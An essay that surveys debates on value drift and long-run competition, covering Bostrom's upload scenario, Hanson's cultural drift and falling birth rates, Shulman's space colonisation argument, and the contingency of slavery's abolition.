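Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, doubts that humanity ever had the control over its future that people who worry about AI often say it could lose. Nobody decided that farming should displace foraging, that states should grow more complex, that slavery should become common or that social hierarchies should harden. Nobody really chose the modern world either. He thinks no generation gets to choose the future while competition is strong or societies change substantially at random.

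In his view, the changes in people's values during the Neolithic transition followed to a significant degree from changes in technology and the economy, and did not drive the transition. People did not first become fonder of hierarchy or more willing to risk disease and then take up farming. The available technology favours some kinds of society over others, and over long enough periods the favoured kinds become common.

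Garfinkel suggests more precise ways to state the worry about AI. Individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives or be unusually dissatisfied with the world. Humanity might also miss a rare opportunity to coordinate and take control for the first time. He adds that missing it would be bad only if the people who took control would have chosen something better than the default. Any of these three outcomes could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended, so alignment work alone may not prevent them.

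One commenter replied that humanity can lose the potential to control its future even if it has never had actual control. A stronger version is that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so shaping this transition is humanity's first and last opportunity. The commenter admitted that this version is less likely to be true, but thought it important enough that people might reasonably plan around it.

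Another commenter doubted that human values would drift very far without new technology, since the values of people 150,000 years ago do not seem very different from ours. Garfinkel agreed that drift has limits and, like Grace, thought that biology anchors human values but need not anchor those of AI. But he distinguished how bad an outcome is from how much freedom people have to choose it. AI could turn out far worse by present values than farming did by foragers' values, even if people today have no less freedom than foragers had.

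A third reply offered vegetarianism as a counterexample. For centuries it has been much more common in India than in China, including southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel accepted that such cultural differences can be important and persistent. For example, most of Europe has been Christian and most of the Middle East Muslim for over a thousand years. But he estimated that without technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC as it did.

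This is a guess, since nobody can rerun history to test it, and it still leaves room for values to explain a good deal. Values may also matter more in future. One participant agreed that value drift had not driven social change over the long run, but expected it to do so as people gain more power to shape their surroundings. Garfinkel likewise thought random drift might matter more if selection weakened, and Hanson believes selection among cultures has already weakened.

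### When competition reshapes minds

Farming changed what people ate and whom they obeyed, but farmers still fell in love, told jokes and played with their children, so its spread was not the kind of catastrophe that value fragility predicts. One likely reason is that competition still depended on human minds and could change them only slowly. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), considers what might happen if technology removed that limit.

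He imagines that people learn to "upload" themselves, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. An upload can copy itself at will. It can also stop doing its own arithmetic and buy the service from a specialised module, then do the same for language and for decisions about its own life. Some uploads enjoy doing these things themselves, but they are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them. The process could end in a rich and intricate economy that contains no conscious beings to benefit from it.

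In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious, but the most competitive way of life is constant, repetitive work. Humour, art, friendship and sport disappear because they take time. Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to assume evolution will go on producing things we value, and he does not predict either outcome. Whole minds of roughly human size could remain the most efficient, for example, if the modules work well only when tailored to one another.

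Play and art have survived fierce competition before, possibly because they work as signals. A peacock's tail is hard to grow, so only a healthy bird can grow a splendid one, and a difficult dance or a clever joke may advertise human abilities in the same way. Bostrom gives several reasons why signalling may not protect play and art in the future. Many such displays exist to attract mates, which uploads do not need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would have an easier way to learn about its abilities than watching it dance. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

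This is another case of extremal Goodhart. Fitness often went together with traits worth having in creatures with human brains and bodies, but it may not in a much wider range of possible minds.

People today do many things that bring no competitive advantage, which seems to count against the theory. They have fewer children than they could afford, and many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi notes that nuclear power is generally safer. Bostrom attributes such behaviour to a mismatch between human nature and present conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks constantly, but few men want this. Humans also reproduce slowly, which has let the economy grow faster than the population and raised incomes. Uploaded minds could double their numbers in days, and average income could then fall to the cost of running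 one.

Assadi adds that technology has recently changed so fast that a practice suited to one set of conditions has little time to spread before the conditions change. If technological progress eventually slows, selection will have longer to act. Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", a temporary period of plenty in which people can keep beliefs and habits that do not help them compete. Whether it is temporary depends on future technology and population, which nobody can forecast with confidence.

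### How long selection takes

Suppose one type of person, firm or upload makes up 1% of a population and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. At first the others outnumber it 99 to 1. That ratio shrinks by about 1% a year, and the two groups are equal after about 460 years. In general, if *s* is the starting share and *g* the yearly advantage:

years until equal = ln((1 − *s*) ÷ *s*) ÷ *g*

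Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln(99) is about 4.6. Dividing 4.6 by 0.01 gives 460. For an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point, dividing by 0.001 gives 4,600.

| Starting share | Yearly growth advantage | Years to reach half | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 point | 460 | 920 |
| 1% | 0.1 point | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| One in a million | 1 point | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| One in a million | 0.1 point | 14,000 | 18,000 |

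Starting out rare does little to delay a type's spread. Making the type ten thousand times rarer at the start only triples the time it needs to reach half the population, whereas cutting its advantage to a tenth makes the wait ten times longer. These periods are long in politics but short compared with the next million years. They could be much shorter for digital minds. If the advantage were one percentage point a day, the type that started at 1% would reach half in about fifteen months.

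The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, that descendants reliably inherit the trait and that nobody responds. In the 460-year case, the type would still make up less than 3% of the population after a century, so people would have plenty of time to react but might see little reason to.

The formula also tracks shares rather than numbers, so the slower type's numbers may be growing even as its share shrinks. Bostrom distinguishes between a type that dies out and one that survives with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He considers both disastrous, because even in the second case others use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. As before, whether Anna would agree depends on how much of what she cares about is possible with a small share of resources.

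### The race for the stars

Competition could be most severe in space, where vast resources have no owner. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson models a wave of colonists who settle around stars and then launch "seeds" towards more distant ones. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, the colonists near the front of the wave will eventually be those who live in whatever way lets them sustain the highest speed. Anyone who stops to build a pleasant civilisation falls behind. The "burning" in the title refers to colonists using up more and more of what they find to go faster.

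Hanson later argued that the mix of colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The number of generations matters too. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, observes that Hanson's colonists make short journeys and so go through many generations, which gives selection many chances to act. If settlers could travel very long distances in one step, they would go through few generations, and competition might favour different strategies.

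Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term future, argues that good values don't have to lose this race. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' methods almost exactly until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating good lives.

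The Eudaimonians are at a disadvantage because their probes must carry some extra instructions. But a self-copying probe already needs propulsion, factories, star maps and a great deal of software, so a directive about what to do after the race adds almost nothing to its mass. Shulman suggests this might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is trivial compared with the effect of chance events such as a collision with a meteorite.

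Even a tiny handicap would be decisive if the competition never ended. But the expansion of the universe limits it, because galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for anyone to reach. As a rough guide to how much this helps, the growth formula implies that a type that began at 1%, with a yearly advantage of one part in a trillion, would need 4.6 trillion years to equal the rest. That is over three hundred times the present age of the universe.

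Shulman's argument depends on the colonists being patient and on each generation of probes copying its instructions faithfully. Hanson agreed that the strategy could work, but said it requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe differs from finding a human with that much patience. He also thinks computers can resist mutation far better than animals can, because they can compare spare copies and correct errors.

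The Eudaimonians must also be able to keep what they have settled. A sceptical commenter pointed out that if attack is easier than defence, they will have to go on spending everything on weapons after the expansion ends. Shulman thought the huge distances between stars would help defenders, and that settlers under threat could at least use their resources quickly. The commenter also asked who would pay to launch such probes. Shulman suspected that a project would attract more support if people expected it to produce something of value rather than only more probes.

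Shulman's reply works better against Hanson's scenario than against Bostrom's. Competitors can postpone pursuing a goal, because an unconscious probe can carry instructions to create conscious people later. They cannot postpone play and consciousness in the same way if their own experience is what matters. An upload that gives up leisure to keep its job needs a time when it can safely have leisure again. In space, the limit on reachable galaxies may provide one by ending the competition, but competition has no obvious end in an economy where rivals can always take one another's customers.

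### Stopping the competition

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He sees three ways to prevent it. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Separate powers could make and keep agreements not to adopt them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals, as foragers on the remote Andaman Islands could until farmers had ships that could reach them. Shulman's patient colonists rely on this kind of defensive advantage.

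Agreements can work without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along one spot each day, and they monitored this themselves. Rival states find such agreements harder because they hide their strength from one another and cannot easily commit to keeping promises. Assadi thinks technology might help, such as through reliable lie detection or automatic penalties, but it might equally make deception easier.

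Bostrom argues that if competition does tend to eliminate what we value, only a "singleton" could control it, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. A single country that protected leisure and so produced less would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would resume between countries. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds. This would change which types are fittest without banning useful machines.

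This solution assumes that the singleton forms in time, wants to protect the right things and can prevent challenges from within. Bostrom acknowledges that it could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. *Will Design Escape Selection?*, a post on Hanson's blog, predicts that any government strong enough to control competition would probably prevent interstellar colonisation, because distant colonies could become rivals. It also predicts that such a government would slowly decay and drag civilisation down with it. Bostrom proposes to solve the problem of distance by giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. This requires the same faithful copying of values that Shulman relies on.

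Assadi uses his three safeguards to estimate a minimum probability of an evolutionary future. If that future is inevitable when all three fail, its probability is at least the chance that they all fail, assuming that humanity does not go extinct or lose power to AI first. Suppose there is a 60% chance that no world government will exist, a 60% chance that agreements will then fail too, and a 50% chance that defence will then offer no lasting protection. The minimum is 18%. Someone who thought the three safeguards equally reliable would need to give each about a 79% chance of working, if the ones before it had failed, to bring the minimum below 1%.

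These inputs are guesses, and the minimum holds only if nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. The minimum also doesn't measure how bad that future would be. Assadi notes that competition helped produce the many good things in the present world, though he sees no reason to expect the fittest arrangements to be the best. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, observes that cooperation often emerges from competition, as it did in multicellular organisms and human societies. He is unsure whether competition or a unified authority will shape the future.

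Timing also matters, because a world government formed after centuries of selection would have leaders shaped by that selection. Colonists who began copying their values perfectly only at that point would preserve whatever values competition had left them.

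## Cultural drift and falling birth rates

Too much competition could eliminate things people value, as in Bostrom's scenario of an economy with no conscious beings left. Robin Hanson has come to worry about too little competition between cultures. He uses the term "cultural drift" for changes in shared norms that selection no longer corrects. He expects drift to weaken the present world civilisation until small religious groups with large families replace it, and his main evidence is the fall in birth rates.

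In this debate, a norm is "adaptive" if it helps the group that holds it survive and spread, and "maladaptive" if it makes the group shrink or disappear. Neither word implies that the norm is good or bad.

### What keeps a culture adapted

People copy one another's habits, and over time the habits of successful groups spread while those of failing groups tend to vanish. Hanson regards this process of cultural evolution as the main reason humans have done so much better than other animals. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares it to driving. A car stays on the road if the bends are gentle enough, the speed low enough and the steering quick enough, but it crashes if too many of these get worse together.

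In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson gives four conditions for cultural evolution to work well. There must be many different cultures, so that some already suit whatever comes next. Selection must be strong, so that successful cultures quickly replace failing ones. The surroundings must change slowly enough for this replacement to keep up. And cultures must not change much at random, or they will drift away from customs that work. He thinks all four conditions were good in 1700 and have become much worse since.

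| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | One or two hundred national cultures, with a single elite culture across them |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often ended failing cultures | Cultures rarely die, and differences in birth rates are the main pressure left |
| Change in surroundings | The world economy doubled about every 1,000 years | It doubles in less than 20 years |
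| Change from within | Most people tried to live as their parents had | Activists and youth movements look for new norms |

These figures are rough, and the count for 1700 probably overstates the variety. Hanson mentions Christianity as a possible exception, and it is a large one, because villages that shared a church also shared many of its rules about marriage. But even if the true number of independent cultures was a hundredth of his figure, variety has still fallen a great deal.

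Hanson argues that cultural evolution can fail even while technology and business improve quickly, because selection works at different levels. One person can try a new phone, and one firm can try a new way of managing stock, so good ideas spread fast through a large, connected world. But no one person can change the age at which people expect their friends to marry, or how much attention a good parent owes a child, because whole societies enforce such norms through law or disapproval. Selection can act on these deep norms only when societies that differ in them do better or worse than one another, and a single world culture leaves few such differences.

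Hanson supports this with analogies from biology and business. He says that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats with many small species, such as reefs, rainforests and rivers, than from large, uniform ones. He also says that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. Yet in Lantz's account of an earlier debate, Hanson told Zvi Mowshowitz that bigger nations, cities and firms produce more innovation per person, unlike bigger species, and that much about the causes of variety remains unknown. These claims could both be true if size helps some kinds of innovation and hurts others, but the tension between them makes his analogies less secure.

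Drift can take norms in any direction, or it can return people to habits that an earlier culture suppressed. Hanson thinks farming societies trained people to work hard, obey, fight and raise many children, against inclinations inherited from foragers. As wealth has removed the pressure to live this way, people have drifted back towards travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity, with less war, religion and self-control. Many people would endorse some of these changes on reflection. Drift could therefore bring a society closer to what its members value while making it less likely to last.

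### When tradition stops fitting

A norm can also become maladaptive because the world changes while the norm stays the same. In *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (2022), the economist Nathan Nunn uses a simple model to explain when people do well to follow tradition and what happens when conditions change.

Members of each generation choose between two actions, only one of which suits the current state of the world. The right action brings a benefit *β* and the wrong one an equal loss. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation and give up nothing to do so. Everyone else gives up an amount *κ* to find out which action is right. A shock occurs in each generation with probability *Δ*, after which the old action is as likely to be wrong as right.

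When most people investigate, copying them is a bargain. When most people copy, they end up copying answers that may be many generations old, and the benefit of copying falls towards zero. The population settles where both strategies do equally well:

share of traditionalists = (*κ* − *Δβ*) ÷ (*κ*(1 − *Δ*))

Tradition survives only if *κ* ÷ *β* is greater than *Δ*, meaning that the burden of investigation is large compared with the risk that the world has changed. For example, if *β* is 1 and *κ* is 0.4, 83% of people follow tradition when the chance of a shock (*Δ*) is 10% per generation. The share falls to 36% when the chance is 30%, and to zero when it is 40%.

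A tradition can be useful even when nobody knows why. Cooks across Latin America have long boiled maize with limestone or ash, which helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents the disease pellagra. The Naskapi people of eastern Canada decided where to hunt by reading the cracks in a burnt shoulder blade. They believed spirits were guiding them, but Nunn explains that the ritual made their choices effectively random, which helps when caribou might learn to avoid predictable hunters. A reformer who judged these customs only by whether the stated reasons for them were true might have abolished both.

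Nunn calls the drawback of tradition "mismatch". After the world changes, only the people who investigate switch immediately. In the society where 83% follow tradition, the model implies that 17% take the newly correct action in the first generation, about half by the fourth, and 90% only by the thirteenth.

The mismatch and drift explanations predict different outcomes once the world settles down. In Nunn's model, mismatch then shrinks with each generation, because anyone who learns the better action is free to take it. Hanson's deep norms can't be corrected this way, because a person who discovers a better norm cannot adopt it alone. Drift would also keep creating new problems even in a stable world.

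If the model is right, many traditions may also have weakened for a good reason. When the world changes quickly, old answers are less reliable and it makes more sense to investigate. Hanson accepts that a fast-changing world needs new norms, but he doubts that the people who promote them are investigating the right question. He thinks youth movements are guided by things that have little to do with whether a society will last.

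### Falling birth rates

Demographers measure fertility by the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. Where few children die, a population needs an average of about 2.1 to replace itself. In 2024 the United Nations put the world average at about 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990, with more than half of all countries below 2.1. That year the figure was about 1.6 in the United States and 0.75 in South Korea, but still near 6 in Chad and a few other African countries. The UN expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slowly.

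In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson calls falling birth rates the clearest example of a maladaptive trend, because healthy species do not decline in times of peace and plenty. He compares two explanations. One is that habits that used to produce children "misfire" in modern conditions. The other is that cultural evolution has become too weak to correct the problem or to stop norms from drifting further from what works.

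He lists nine ways that habits might be misfiring. Contraception lets people enjoy sex and marriage with fewer children. People pursue status by moving to cities and spending longer in education, and children limit the freedom that some people prize. Media show high-status lives in detail and raise expectations, while better entertainment competes with family life. Pensions replace children as security in old age, and relatives who could help with childcare live further away. Crowded cities may make the world seem overpopulated, and indoor life may disrupt people's daily rhythms.

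The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking told the economist Dean Spears that, by his own calculations, the fall in birth rates comes mainly from people having two children where they once had six or seven. Even if everyone who had chosen to remain childless had children, he said, total births would change little. If so, the reasons parents stop at two explain much more of the fall than the reasons people avoid parenthood altogether.

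Misfiring and drift are compatible, since contraception might start a decline that weak selection then fails to reverse. Falling birth rates alone therefore cannot show that drift is occurring. Hanson's distinctive claim is that correction used to be faster. To estimate how much faster, he asked five AI language models how quickly healthy cultural evolution would correct such misfirings. The median answer was 5.5 times as fast as today, so a problem that once took 50 years to fix would now take 275. He concludes that culture is "indeed broken", but a language model's guess about an unmeasured quantity is hardly evidence for this.

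Hanson first suspected a deeper problem when he noticed about half a dozen cultural trends that all reduced fertility. But random drift should raise fertility in some places and lower it in others. When many trends lower it in many countries, a shared cause such as wealth, contraception or schooling seems more likely. Hanson can reply that people everywhere are reverting to the same forager habits, or that people now share one world culture and therefore the same mistakes. The first reply relies on the effects of wealth, as several of the rival explanations do. The second explains why fertility changes in the same direction across countries, but not why it falls.

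The high-fertility exceptions show that norms matter. Many Haredi Jews, who follow a strict form of Orthodox Judaism, live in modern cities and still have large families, so modern conditions do not make low fertility inevitable. But their example doesn't explain why everyone else's norms changed. China's government knows low fertility is a problem and has far more control over its society than most, yet Hanson thinks it is doing nothing on the scale required. That suggests the trend is hard to correct, which both theories would predict.

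Falling fertility is also only one trend, which is weak support for a theory about culture in general. Hanson suggests that drift may also explain rising mental illness and drug addiction, overcomplicated laws, and excessive spending on schools and medicine. However, he would need to show that these trends make societies less likely to last, not just that they are expensive or unpleasant. Low fertility is his best case because it affects a group's survival so directly. So far, there is better evidence that low fertility is maladaptive and slow to correct than that cultural drift causes it.

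### If the Amish kept doubling

The Amish are a Christian group in North America who restrict their use of technology and contact with outsiders. Hanson says they number about 400,000 and have doubled every 20 years for more than a century. At that rate they would pass 8 billion in about 290 years. He compares them to the early Christians, who he says doubled equally fast for three centuries before they took over the Roman Empire.

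The Amish would become a majority sooner if the rest of the world's population shrank. At 1.6 births per woman, each generation is about 76% the size of the one before. If the other 8 billion people began shrinking at that rate now, the two populations would be equal in size in roughly 220 years, at around 900 million each.

The projection depends on how many children couples have and how many of those children stay in the group. The table's figures are illustrative and based on the assumptions of 27 years between generations and no early deaths. The top row shows one combination that produces a 20-year doubling time.

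| Children per couple | Share who stay | Doubling time | Time from 400,000 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 20 years | 290 years |
| 6 | 60% | 32 years | 450 years |
| 4 | 85% | 35 years | 500 years |
| 3 | 85% | 77 years | 1,100 years |
| 3 | 60% | Never doubles | Never |

Small changes in family life could therefore delay the takeover by centuries or prevent it. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* suggests that a growing Amish population might rediscover liberal values and split, or that birth rates elsewhere might recover because people like having children. Growth could also change the Amish. A group of 400,000 can rely on the surrounding society for hospitals, trade and defence, but a group of 400 million would have to provide most of these itself and might lose some of the customs that keep its families large.

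Ivan offers another reason for doubt. A modern civilisation with low birth rates could perhaps survive by drawing in people from communities with larger families. In Israel, people leave the strictest religious communities for more moderate ones, whose children may in turn become secular. Many of Ivan's friends in San Francisco and New York have few children, but their parents or grandparents had large families. Before modern times, deaths outnumbered births in European cities, yet the cities lasted for centuries because newcomers kept arriving.

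Hanson replies that people who leave strict groups are drawn to a large, rich society, and will have nothing comparable to join once it has shrunk. The numbers partly support him. Suppose the mainstream has 1.6 births per woman, and a strict group has six children per couple, 15% of whom leave. The strict group must be about half the mainstream's size before its leavers can keep the mainstream's numbers steady. If 40% leave, a group one-fifth the size is enough. Europe's cities could rely on newcomers from the countryside because it was so much larger. The Amish are far too few to sustain the mainstream this way today, though a broader mix of religious and rural communities might.

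Hanson also expects innovation to stop during the decline. If each generation is 76% the size of the last, all future generations together will contain only about 3.2 times as many people as the present one. If each person produces ideas at the same rate as today, those generations will add only about as many discoveries as three generations of the present size would. Hanson draws on economic models in which a shrinking population limits total discoveries, especially one by Charles Jones.

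Ivan's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, calls this the weakest part of the argument. It notes that Jones says his results are not a forecast, and that innovation has been very uneven through history. It also quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who thinks scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size and would worry more if only 100,000 people were left. Hanson thinks Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap AI with human-level ability could keep the economy growing, but doubts it will arrive before the decline is well advanced. Ivan thinks this is too pessimistic given recent progress in AI.

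Even if the projection holds, the decline need not be permanent. Hanson expects the Amish or similar groups to develop technology, trade widely, grow rich and form a new world culture. That culture would drift too, and the cycle would repeat until someone solved the problem.

### Survival and values

The worry that a culture with admirable values might die out is easy to confuse with the worry that a culture might last for a million years with values that people today would reject on reflection. "Maladaptive" describes only the culture that dies out. In Hanson's scenario, the present world culture dies out, and people who dislike some of its values inherit the world.

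*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose perspective this is a problem, since selection seems to be working as it should if liberal societies stop having children and the Amish replace them. Hanson answered in the comments that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it, just as Romans who liked their culture had reason to prevent its fall. The outside view helps them see the danger. He added that the collapse of such a global culture would probably do widespread damage.

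This answer makes survival a means to other ends. A culture has to last to protect anything, but it gains nothing by lasting if it gives up everything its members cared about. Ivan suspects that the argument is circular, because the wish to protect certain values from selection may be what makes a culture maladaptive. Hanson's solution is to choose a few things worth saving and combine them with habits that help a group survive. He would first choose open intellectual inquiry, which he thinks the Amish and Haredim do not value much.

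Hanson's recorded conversation with Katja Grace shows how hard that choice could be. They were discussing AI, but the problem is the same. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson described a ladder of values. A person might accept the loss of a song if people still enjoy hip hop, the loss of hip hop if they still enjoy music, and the loss of music if they still enjoy something equally complex and skilful. Hanson knew of no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they actually value, and she gave particular weight to conscious experience that someone enjoys. A world run by the Amish would contain plenty of that, so Grace might accept it even though it would lose what Hanson most wants to keep.

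Grace also asked whether humanity could delay change to gain more control over future values. Hanson thought this would make little difference in the long run. He asked Mowshowitz whether people dared to restrain the competition that had driven history, and Mowshowitz asked in return whether they dared to leave it unrestrained. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, thought the pace mattered most. He suggested that people would accept a change of 1% per generation even if the eventual result was very different.

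Ivan asked Hanson why he would mourn his own culture when he was so relaxed about strange descendants. Hanson said that he first wants something to continue, and then wants to influence what it is like. In the earlier debates, his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances. The drift theory is consistent with this prediction because maladapted cultures disappear, but it implies that people with the values of today's majority may have few of those descendants.

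Some critics reply that many recent changes in norms came from better reasoning. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, repeats his view that rapid changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason". The word "mostly" allows for important exceptions, and how a norm arose does not determine whether it will last. For example, people might decide after careful reflection that women should have the same opportunities as men, and they could be right even if birth rates fall and the society shrinks as a result. Conversely, Nunn's examples of maize and caribou hunting show that a custom based on false beliefs can keep people alive.

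Hanson's scenario looks milder than the futures that value fragility predicts. He does not expect extinction, and Ivan's first reaction was that it didn't sound too bad. A few centuries of decline matter little over billions of years if a later civilisation recovers what was lost. Hanson is unsure that it would. He thinks open inquiry gained its status from the early successes of science and industry, and that the next civilisation might define itself by avoiding what it saw as our mistakes. Even so, later generations could rediscover open inquiry unless something permanently prevented them, and drift alone does not cause that kind of lock-in.

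### Hanson's remedies

Hanson admits he has no attractive solution. Restoring the conditions of 1700 would mean either dividing the world into many isolated cultures, which would slow innovation, or bringing back poverty, war and disease. Such harsh selection might also destroy the things he wants to protect.

A gentler way to increase variety is to encourage more of what Hanson calls cults, small groups that live by very different rules and whose children stay in the group. Most unusual communities lose their children to the mainstream when they go to college. Since few cults have lasted, Hanson suggests that society might need to support ten or a hundred times as many. Society would then have to tolerate groups whose views on education, democracy or the sexes most people find appalling.

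Another option is to let markets govern more of life. Firms try many approaches and lose money when they fail, so a profit motive could restore variety and selection. Hanson mentions governments run for profit, and orphanages that could raise children and sell them at 18. He acknowledges that the orphanage proposal would be slavery under current law, and says only that it belongs on the list of possible solutions. Most people would consider it a far worse problem than the low fertility it is meant to fix.

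Markets might also neglect the distant future. Hanson blames a British court ruling from the late 1800s that, in his account, banned foundations from simply reinvesting their money forever. He thinks such foundations would have grown until they pushed interest rates down to the economy's growth rate, which would have made investors care more about distant events. At 5% interest, a payment of $1 million due in 200 years is worth about $58 today, while at 2% it is worth about $19,000.

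Hanson thinks AI would do less to solve cultural drift than it might seem to. AI workers could multiply as fast as Bostrom's uploads, which would restore strong selection. But the AIs would probably learn their norms from human culture, and could share a single culture that drifts too. If safety rules keep AI culture close to human culture, he expects the two to decline together.

His favoured remedy is futarchy, a form of government he invented in which people choose a goal and use betting markets to judge which policies would best achieve it. Few voters would make sacrifices to "prevent cultural drift", so he proposes a goal they might treat as sacred, such as getting a million people to live in space as soon as possible. People would be proud to make sacrifices for such a goal and ashamed to abandon it. A declining civilisation could not achieve this goal, so the government would have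 to stop the decline. Protecting nature would not work as the goal, because a shrinking society could still do it.

Hanson's plan resembles the set-up that makes value fragile, because a powerful institution would pursue a stand-in for what people want. The goal's sacred status would also make it harder to change course. Markets might indicate that suppressing open inquiry, which Hanson hopes to save, is the fastest way to fill space colonies. He has considered adding open inquiry to the official goal, but each addition would make the main aim harder to achieve and agreement harder to reach. He would rather bet that a competent government would change only what it had to, and that open inquiry would not obstruct the goal.

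## The abolition of slavery and the contingency of moral progress

Hanson relies on selection to remove bad norms. Others hope that people will notice and correct their moral mistakes, and the abolition of slavery is the usual example. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1750 and is legal nowhere today. If most societies would have abolished it sooner or later, value drift may be less dangerous than it looks, because people tend to correct such mistakes. If abolition took a lot of luck, people today may hold other values that are just as wrong and that nobody has corrected, and making those values permanent would be a disaster.

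In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that abolition may well have been contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone differently from a similar starting point. He draws heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* explains how the British campaign against the slave trade began.

### How slavery became illegal

Slavery was ordinary for most of recorded history. It was central to ancient Greece and Rome, and by one estimate a third of people in the Chinese province of Liaodong were enslaved in 1626. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas. Enslaved people resisted in every period, but Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that no movement before the eighteenth century aimed to abolish slavery itself. Earlier critics had challenged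 particular practices, such as Spain's enslavement of Native Americans.

Quakers in Philadelphia founded the first antislavery society in 1775, according to The New York Review of Books. Activists in London began their campaign against the British slave trade in 1787.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1777 | Vermont's constitution outlaws slavery |
| 1791 | Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, begin a successful revolution |
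| 1794 | France abolishes slavery, but Napoleon restores it eight years later |
| 1807 | Britain abolishes its slave trade |
| 1833 | Britain passes a law to free enslaved people in most of its empire |
| 1848 | France abolishes slavery permanently |
| 1865 | The United States abolishes slavery |
| 1888 | Brazil becomes the last country in the Americas to do so |
| 1909 | China abolishes slavery for good |
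| 1942 | Ethiopia abolishes slavery |
| 1962 | Saudi Arabia and Yemen abolish slavery |
| 1980 | Mauritania abolishes slavery, though owning people becomes a crime only in 2007 |

Abolition took about two centuries, and as late as the 1930s roughly a fifth of Ethiopia's population was still enslaved.

Forced labour also returned on a large scale in countries that had long since abolished slavery or serfdom. Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers during the Second World War, and at the peak they made up a quarter of its workforce. Soviet forced labour peaked at about 6 million people in 1946, or 8% of the working population. In the United States, the constitutional amendment that ended slavery made an exception for punishment. From 1901 the state of Mississippi used that exception to run a profitable prison farm where inmates picked cotton under threat of whipping.

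### Was slavery already dying?

Many people assume that industry made slavery unprofitable. The historian Eric Williams put forward the best-known version of this theory in 1944, arguing that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were in decline and its manufacturers no longer needed them.

MacAskill agrees with later historians, especially Seymour Drescher, who found that slavery was still thriving. Just before abolition, British colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined. Emancipation raised the price of sugar in Britain by about half. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, 40% of its annual spending. Suppressing the slave trade cost Britain almost 2% of its national income for sixty years. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

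Machines might later have made slavery unprofitable, but mechanical cotton harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War. Slaveholders throughout history have also used people as servants, soldiers and officials, and for sex, and Brown thinks powerful people would have gone on exploiting others in these ways if the law had let them.

This evidence is enough to reject the claim that slavery was dying out on its own. It is weaker evidence against the idea that economic growth indirectly encouraged abolition. When 80,000 Hours asked Brown about this idea, he said the best version would be that a growing middle class was rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves. He doesn't really believe it, but he thinks historians still need to explain why abolition and the Industrial Revolution began in the same country at about the same time.

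### The British campaign

Moral disapproval of slavery was much older than the campaign to abolish it. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, says that nearly every moral and religious tradition had called slavery unnatural in some way, but that people justified it or accepted it as how the world worked. He focuses mainly on the gap between holding a value and acting on it. Many eighteenth-century Britons, for example, were horrified when they learned about the slave trade but did nothing to oppose it.

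The American Revolution helped make the discomfort that both sides already felt about the slave trade politically useful. American patriots blamed British merchants for the trade, and the British blamed American planters. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, explains that losing the American colonies made Britons unusually willing to consider moral reform of their empire. Evangelicals then used the cause to try to make piety fashionable, and Quakers used it to try to strengthen their identity as a group.

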